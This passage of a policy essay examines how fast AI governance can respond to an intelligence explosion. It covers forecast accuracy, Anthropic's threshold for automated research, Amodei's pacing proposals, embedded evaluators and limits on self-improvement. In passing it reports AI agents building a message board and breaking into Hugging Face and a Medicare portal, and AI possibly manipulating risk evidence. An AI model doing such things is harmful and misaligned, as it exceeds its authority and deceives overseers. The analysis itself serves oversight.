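Enforcement was also unusually easy. A central bank can carry out its own decision to buy bonds. A vaccine maker can't sell its product until the regulator agrees, so it has a strong reason to hand over its data quickly. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, which made joining attractive.

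A company in the United States can start using a new AI model for its own research without anyone's permission, so it loses nothing if a regulator is slow. There is no agreed numerical threshold for when research has become dangerously fast. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has shared the details of its framework for reviewing models only with a select group of companies. The FDA, by contrast, published its vaccine criteria before the results came in, so outsiders could judge whether it kept to them.

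The preparations had taken a long time. Two chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants could destroy ozone, 13 years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The Federal Reserve designed its lending programmes under pressure in 2008 and had them ready for the next crisis. No one will have earlier experience to draw on in the first intelligence explosion, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. Smaller incidents can provide some practice. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, led OpenAI to adopt its 30-minute rule.

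### How far AI moves during a response

A simple calculation shows what a response delay costs. METR estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues,

growth during the delay = 2^(delay in months / 3.6)

A one-year delay contains 3.3 doublings, which multiply to about ten. Applied to the responses above, the formula gives:

| Response | Delay | Growth in time horizons at today's pace |
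|---|---|---|
| Incident report under the RAISE Act | 3 days | 2% |
| Any one-week response | 7 days | 5% |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 15 days | 10% |
| FDA review of the first Covid-19 vaccine | 21 days | 14% |
| Wait between quarterly summaries | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| From OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to the accord's deadline for minimum standards | 6.4 months | 3.4-fold |
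| Montreal Protocol decision of 1990 | 8 months | 5-fold |
| Any one-year response | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Any three-year response | 36 months | 1,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 2,000-fold |

The last row shows how much time horizons would grow if a law took as long today as the EU's did. If they doubled every seven months, they would increase 50-fold. They grew more slowly while the EU was negotiating.

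Because the growth compounds, shortening the longest delays reduces it most. Cutting a one-year response to six months reduces the growth from tenfold to about threefold, while cutting a one-week response to one day barely changes it. Responding within a day could still matter a great deal, because an incident can spread quickly even when AI isn't improving. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes while its software's capabilities stayed the same. A regulator that needs a week may be fast enough to update a safety standard but far too late to stop a break-in.

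The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, whereas in a runaway process it would shrink. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a one-year delay would allow about 14-fold growth instead of tenfold, and a two-year delay about 1,400-fold instead of 100-fold. Lawmakers who planned for today's pace would underestimate growth by a factor of about 1.4 after one year and about 14 after two.

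Task length is only a rough measure of capability. The best public models have time horizons of about 27 hours, so a thousandfold increase would mean tasks that take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Nobody has a test with tasks that long, and it is unclear what passing one would show. METR's estimate comes largely from software tasks, and abilities that are harder to test may grow more slowly.

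Danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a system can complete. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal needed only about an hour. A small improvement could give a system a new dangerous ability, while a large one might add none. The growth figures are more useful for estimating how outdated a rule may be when it takes effect. If lawmakers base a rule on agents that can work alone for a day, and it takes effect when agents can work alone for two weeks, the rule may address the wrong dangers.

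### The case for waiting

Slow lawmaking has advantages, and the EU's AI Act is a good example. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, it would have had a new law that regulated AI systems by their intended use just as ChatGPT appeared. Because lawmakers were still negotiating, they could add duties for general-purpose models. Postponing the duties for high-risk systems was also defensible, since companies would otherwise have had to meet requirements before the standards for checking compliance were ready.

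Fast action can also be wrong. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at a US army base, the government decided within weeks to vaccinate the whole country. It had standing institutions, a plan and a clear sense of urgency, but the epidemic it forecast never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme that December, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disorder in roughly one in 100,000 of them.

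Early rules may also be hard to undo. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that the AI Act may be premature and could tie institutions to an approach that does not suit the way AI develops, and it expects the Act to be difficult to amend. This year's postponement shows that the EU can change the dates, but changing the basic approach would probably take much longer.

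A government that has the power to act quickly can also abuse that power quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favours. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, argues that the Trump administration has already used export controls to punish Anthropic, and that a review is voluntary "in name only" if companies that refuse can expect punishment. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

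These are good reasons to be careful about what a rule restricts, but weaker reasons to put off collecting information. If a reporting duty turns out to be pointless, companies will have wasted some staff time and a legislature can repeal it. Collingridge recommended this kind of easily corrected decision. A mistaken limit on research does more harm, because it could delay medical treatments by years.

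Waiting is worthwhile when it brings useful information before the danger grows much larger. The three years the EU spent on the AI Act met that condition fairly well, because the models of 2021 could do little harm by themselves. During an intelligence explosion, three more years of evidence might lead to a much better law, but by then the systems it was meant to restrain could be impossible to regulate.

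## Forecasts and surveys: how well rapid change has been predicted

Slow institutions can still act in time if they start early, but that requires someone to foresee the change. Vinge argued that nobody could predict what would happen after greater-than-human intelligence arrived. It is too soon to test that claim, but forecasters have made many predictions about AI for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show which kinds of change people foresee well.

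### A year of forecasts, scored

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
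| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Scores on all five tests rose steeply, and the forecasters predicted most of the rise. They were less accurate about AI's effects. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure in the survey was outdated. They would still have predicted only about $19 billion if they had started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and assumed the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters did.

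They also expected public concern to grow much faster than it did. This error matters for control because a government that relied on public alarm to pass a law would have found less of it than it expected.

The forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, those who expected this by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. A good forecasting record over one year is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the next ten years.

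### Progress that came early

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and scores them on how few moves they need. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

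People had bet on this with play money on Manifold in the first half of the year. In *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, traders gave a 52% chance of a verified score of 50% before January 2027. In *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, they gave a 16% chance of matching the human baseline, and one trader thought it was below 1%. Whether a model has now matched the baseline depends on whether the adapted setup counts. ARC Prize had meanwhile lowered the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, but that raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

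The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Early in 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* expected about 30% by the end of the year, but gave a one-in-three chance to 40% or more. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was higher than the traders expected but well within their range.

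Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In *Wave 2* (2025) of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Bazir reports their answers in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

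In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed five things on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and she expected to be right about four of them. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By late October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of theoretical computer science relied, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

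Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

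Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong. METR's estimate could also be too high. If the true overall figure is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

### Dates that passed quietly

Other predictions were far too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service, in Austin, in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car.

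Self-driving cars took longer than the early demonstrations suggested because a car that handles 99% of situations is still unsafe. Engineers had to deal with many rare situations, each of which taught them little about the next. The last few per cent of research could be similarly hard to automate. If so, AI's share of research could climb quickly to 90% and then stall, and anyone who extended the early trend would predict full automation too early.

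Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that this forecast was wrong. He predicted instead that AI would make research engineering inside the leading companies perhaps twice as fast, a speedup Anthropic may already have exceeded.

### The "AI 2027" scorecard

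The best-known dated forecast is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. The story contains enough numbers for readers to check it as it comes due:

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
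| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months between the top US companies |
| Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index, possibly more |
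| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Leading company secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not achieved |
| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Probably ahead of schedule |

The forecasters, who now work as the AI Futures Project, graded their own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That number depends on the weighting. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. An outsider's count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. Most of the others were still emerging or too early to test.

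By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario's biggest miss was public attention to AI, which again grew more slowly than predicted. After METR published its Anthropic study, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In February, this had been one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario.

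The forecasters also changed their own dates. Over 2025 they came to expect slower progress, but in spring 2026 AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In November the whole group forecast that a harder milestone, AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. Other experts changed their minds that month too, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

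The scenario has described the general course of events well. Its timing is less certain, because the same people, looking at the same trends, moved their dates by more than a year within a few months.

### What experts expect of an intelligence explosion

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it asked them how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Opinion was spread almost evenly across the scale, with 12% of those who answered considering the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

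*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a later round with 2,778 respondents. They gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Respondents asked instead about automating every occupation gave 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers were not carefully thought out.

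The surveys were more accurate about narrower achievements. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that AI had won at top-level poker in 2019, the year researchers expected, and had learned to explain its moves in a computer game four years earlier than they expected.

Interviews reveal more of people's reasoning than surveys do, but they reach fewer people. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about automating their own work, and they expected AI to help most with coding and debugging. A forecaster in a later METR study cited these interviews as evidence that faster research also needs novelty and open-ended planning, which the usual tests hardly measure.

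That study, METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), has come closest to asking directly about an intelligence explosion. It surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and 10 "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. METR asked them how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure of progress was effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

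The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI was already beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. A similar assumption about day-long tasks made little difference, since many forecasters already expected AI to master those by 2027.

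The two groups disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or a doubling of world energy use within one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the damage. Eighteen people are too few to represent either group, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

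LEAP is larger, and its members are highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 the panel forecast "AGI", defined as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work for at most five times the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

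The same survey shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The expert median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The wording of one LEAP question also misled readers. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would later agree that the world matched a given scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported their answers as the scenario's probability. Those can differ, since someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute added a correction to *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out the error.

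### Why small errors grow

Even a good forecaster would struggle with a runaway process, because small errors in the inputs grow over time. Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first six months after full automation, and λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.6. The growth equation then gives these gains for three similar values of r:

| r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
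|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 3.8-fold | 36-fold | 220-fold |
| 1 | 4-fold | 64-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 4.2-fold | 170-fold | 65,000-fold |

After one year the highest and lowest figures differ by about 10%, too little for current measurements to detect, but after five years they differ almost 300-fold. Published estimates of r vary much more than these three values.

The effect of an error in the start date also grows over time. If the loop with an r of 1.2 starts six months earlier than a forecaster believes, software is twice as good as forecast after one year and six times as good after five. But the forecast date for reaching any given level is still only six months off. It is therefore easier to predict roughly when a danger will arrive than how capable AI will be on a fixed date.

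Forecasts can depend more on how much AI speeds up programmers now, which is uncertain, than on the exact speed chosen as the goal. The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a simple model of automated coding that estimates when programmers will work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives them, beyond their normal pace, doubles at regular intervals. If AI now makes them twice as fast and the extra speed doubles every five months, reaching the goal takes 21 months. If they are now only 1.2 times as fast, it takes 33 months, and if they are four times as fast, it takes 13. Raising the goal from 20 to 32 times adds less than four months.

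Forecasts that extend a trend also depend on which years of data they use. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra looks back at a January forecast that time horizons would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave 16 hours for the same date, the trend since 2024 gave 43, and the trend for 2025 alone gave 54.

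Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The original forecast may turn out to be closer than the revised one, but METR's November figure of 27 hours doesn't establish this because it comes from different tasks.

### What planners can still rely on

Forecasters have predicted trends in AI better than the effects of those trends. They can extend a series of past test results, but a new ability can have effects with no precedent. Even with an accurate forecast of hacking scores, OpenAI would not have known that its agents would build a message board and break into another company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end, but calls what would follow a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" (*Import AI 455*, 2026).

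Planners can use forecasts of trends for about a year ahead if they take the whole range seriously. Cotra's three extrapolations ran from 16 to 54 hours, and METR's latest figure falls within that range, so a plan that worked only at 16 hours would already have failed. Forecasters had also given the year's biggest surprises probabilities such as 16% or 20%, but a government that prepared only for the median forecast would not have been ready for them.

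Forecasts also need frequent revision. One of the most detailed models of AI progress failed within three months, by its makers' own account. A law may stay in force for years, so writing a forecast date into it is risky. Tying the law to a trigger event is safer. METR's pilot suggests that people with different views could accept AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects as the trigger.

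Some decisions don't need a precise date. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Even if that happens a year later, a law proposed today would arrive too late if it took 39 months, as the EU's AI Act did.

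## Rules set in advance: company thresholds, resident evaluators and speed limits

If a response takes a year, people may spend eight months of it understanding the problem and deciding what to do. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a warning and what should follow could save most of that time. At the pace METR measures, AI time horizons would grow about twofold during a four-month response, compared with tenfold during a year-long one. Agreement may also be easier early on, before anyone knows whose model will trigger the rule.

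A rule set in advance needs a measurable trigger, someone outside the company who can see it, a prepared response and the power to enforce it. The futures exchange had all of these in the Flash Crash of 2010, because prices were public and the exchange had already programmed its computers to pause trading. Anthropic has written a rule of this kind for its research, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the rule's condition.

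### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It sets a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

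- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as its best sustained pace from before AI helped much.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or compute.
- Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

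Anthropic can act before the evidence is complete, because expectations count as well as observations. But it has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. The threshold of 2 is also well within the range of METR's estimates.

Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision deals with a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process. That decision fits its aim, but a company in this position would depend on AI for much of its research, and people might no longer be able to check the work even though the threshold had not been met.

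### Four months of doubt

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and it amended the document twice within fifteen days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported on the second. Together with METR's review and Anthropic's other publications, they show how the company's position changed:

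| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The revised threshold takes effect. |
| 15 July | Anthropic has the models that METR later assesses. |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research. |
| 26 October | It warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
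| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. |
| 9 November | Anthropic says it does not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, but is uncertain. |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold. |

The last two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is based on "what we expect from future models". The prospectus does not specify which models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its study but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner had found no announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages, so people who didn't read the prospectus could easily have missed it.

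METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed the threshold. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's public findings, without seeing the redacted evidence, that Anthropic had crossed it. Those findings cover progress up to October, so Cotra could be right about the autumn even if the researchers are right about July.

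If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic recognised this 118 days late, long enough for time horizons to double at METR's measured pace. Such a delay can happen without anyone hiding anything, because benchmarks can measure the results of research only after it has produced a model. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models had also reached the top of the company's best task-based tests, which could no longer measure further improvement.

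An earlier warning would help. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes treating a threefold acceleration of software progress as dangerous and a twofold one as the warning sign. It also notes that a sudden acceleration would leave little time between the two. In the loop that Chan and colleagues project, the pace would rise from two to three times its starting value in about three months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the whole warning period could pass between two reports.

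### What crossing the threshold sets off

Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports on all these measures, with review by at least one outside expert. The records address a danger that Anthropic described to investors, according to Zinner: as AI takes over more of the development work, parts of it could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

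None of these measures would slow the research. The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them before it continues.

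A close race in which one competitor is careless fits neither description. That may well be the usual situation, since the top US companies were at most about two months apart in late 2025. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but people would then have to decide during the emergency.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise because it thought that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, reports that many people who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers argue that honesty about constraints is better than promises nobody will keep, but they worry that other companies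 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic originally hoped that reaching an important threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act as well. That can work only if they believe Anthropic both when it says it has crossed a threshold and when it says it hasn't.

### A company that grades itself

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development continues. The board and a trust that helps govern the company need to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers pose.

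The two executives who would have to declare that the feedback loop had become dangerous face strong pressure to continue. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to close the loop, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

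Safeguards can also fail through honest mistakes. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report disclosed a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. Anthropic also recognises that AI systems may by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and recommends that developers allow for the possibility that those systems have manipulated the evidence.

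Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, public or private, if the trust that helps to govern the company asks for one. Otherwise it requires one only when Anthropic has decided that a model crosses the threshold and has redacted information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. So unless the trust asks for a review, the policy does not require one when Anthropic judges that a model is below the threshold.

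### What Amodei promises and what he asks for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules that bind every leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

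Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators.

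Eleven weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law and announced some voluntary measures. The table draws on the summary by Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, and on Anthropic's policy:

| Principle | What Amodei asks the law to require | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a leading model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | A report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks |
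| Testing and audits | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who can block both releases and internal training | Outside review in some cases, without power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access at every leading company | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | A wait of 14 days |
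| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | The next model's main training starts at least six weeks late, and new releases wait for better filters against misuse |

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei's firmest promise concerns the resident evaluators. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, so the company can end them.

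Amodei did not present these measures as a response to the threshold, and he said no incident had caused the delay in training. They came 20 days after Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. They go further than the policy's planned response because they slow some of the work. But Anthropic decided on them at the time, and no rule would require it to repeat them.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to one that Anthropic can no longer stop, the waits add up to only 84 days. Even this assumes that research stops during each wait, but in practice older models would keep working. On the same assumption, six 90-day waits would add up to about a year and a half, but Anthropic will not adopt the longer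 wait on its own.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could find the kind of information METR obtained in its study, such as when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders usually see only the public release, but a model can start helping to build its successor as soon as staff get it.

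The study also had limits that a permanent arrangement could keep or remove. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and controlled which evidence METR could publish. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for an authority that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation and can only report what they see. A law could guarantee their access and require their findings to go to an agency with the power to act.

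Even evaluators with no such power could shorten some delays. When OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, they advised that the test did not need to stop. An evaluator on the premises could have reported the board to people who had no stake in finishing the test. This works only if those people read the report quickly, and the Medicare case shows that they may not.

### Where to set a speed limit

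A speed limit on self-improvement has to define what counts as self-improvement. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and to make their chips calculate more efficiently. He wants to draw a line somewhere between these uses and a future model that might build its successor without any human involvement.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because a model's abilities are only part of the danger. A model that suggests code for a person to approve might need lighter rules than an equally capable one that can start training runs by itself.

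The AI Futures Project has made more specific proposals. It published them in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four kinds of limit:

| Limit | Example | What auditors would check |
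|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving models | All compute goes to running models for customers | Any use of compute for training or research |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | How the company divides its compute |
| A minimum age for models that do AI research | Nine months since the end of training | Which models the company uses for research |
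| A maximum level of risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per month | The company's whole case that its work is safe |

The second limit would leave at most 5% of compute for capabilities research. AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments, so the limit would restrict both. It would work whether or not extra labour can make up for scarce compute. The company could still earn money from its customers. It would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, which would make it risky and unprofitable to disguise capabilities research as safety research.

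A limit set as a fixed share of compute becomes less strict as software improves. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If that continued, in 19 months 5% of a company's compute would achieve as much as all of it does today. The limit should slow that improvement, but nobody knows by how much. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. They suggest using a combined index such as Epoch's, including some private tests that companies can't train for.

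The third limit is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The effect of a wait depends on how far the newest model is ahead of the ones that may do research. At METR's measured pace, time horizons would grow by these amounts during each proposed wait:

| Wait | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 60 days | 1.5-fold |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold |

A 14-day wait has little effect today, but a fixed wait becomes stricter as the loop speeds up. A company that could produce a new generation every two weeks would produce about 26 in a year. With a 90-day wait, and each generation building the next, it would produce no more than four. Ord proved that a singularity requires rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short, and a fixed wait prevents that for any improvement that requires a new model. Companies could still use old models to write better tools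 for those same models, which takes much less time.

How well a mandatory wait slowed development would depend on its wording. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release many small upgrades that each fall just short. It could also keep training a model and dispute when the training ended. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security research, but some of that work, such as finding out why a model makes mistakes, also makes models more capable.

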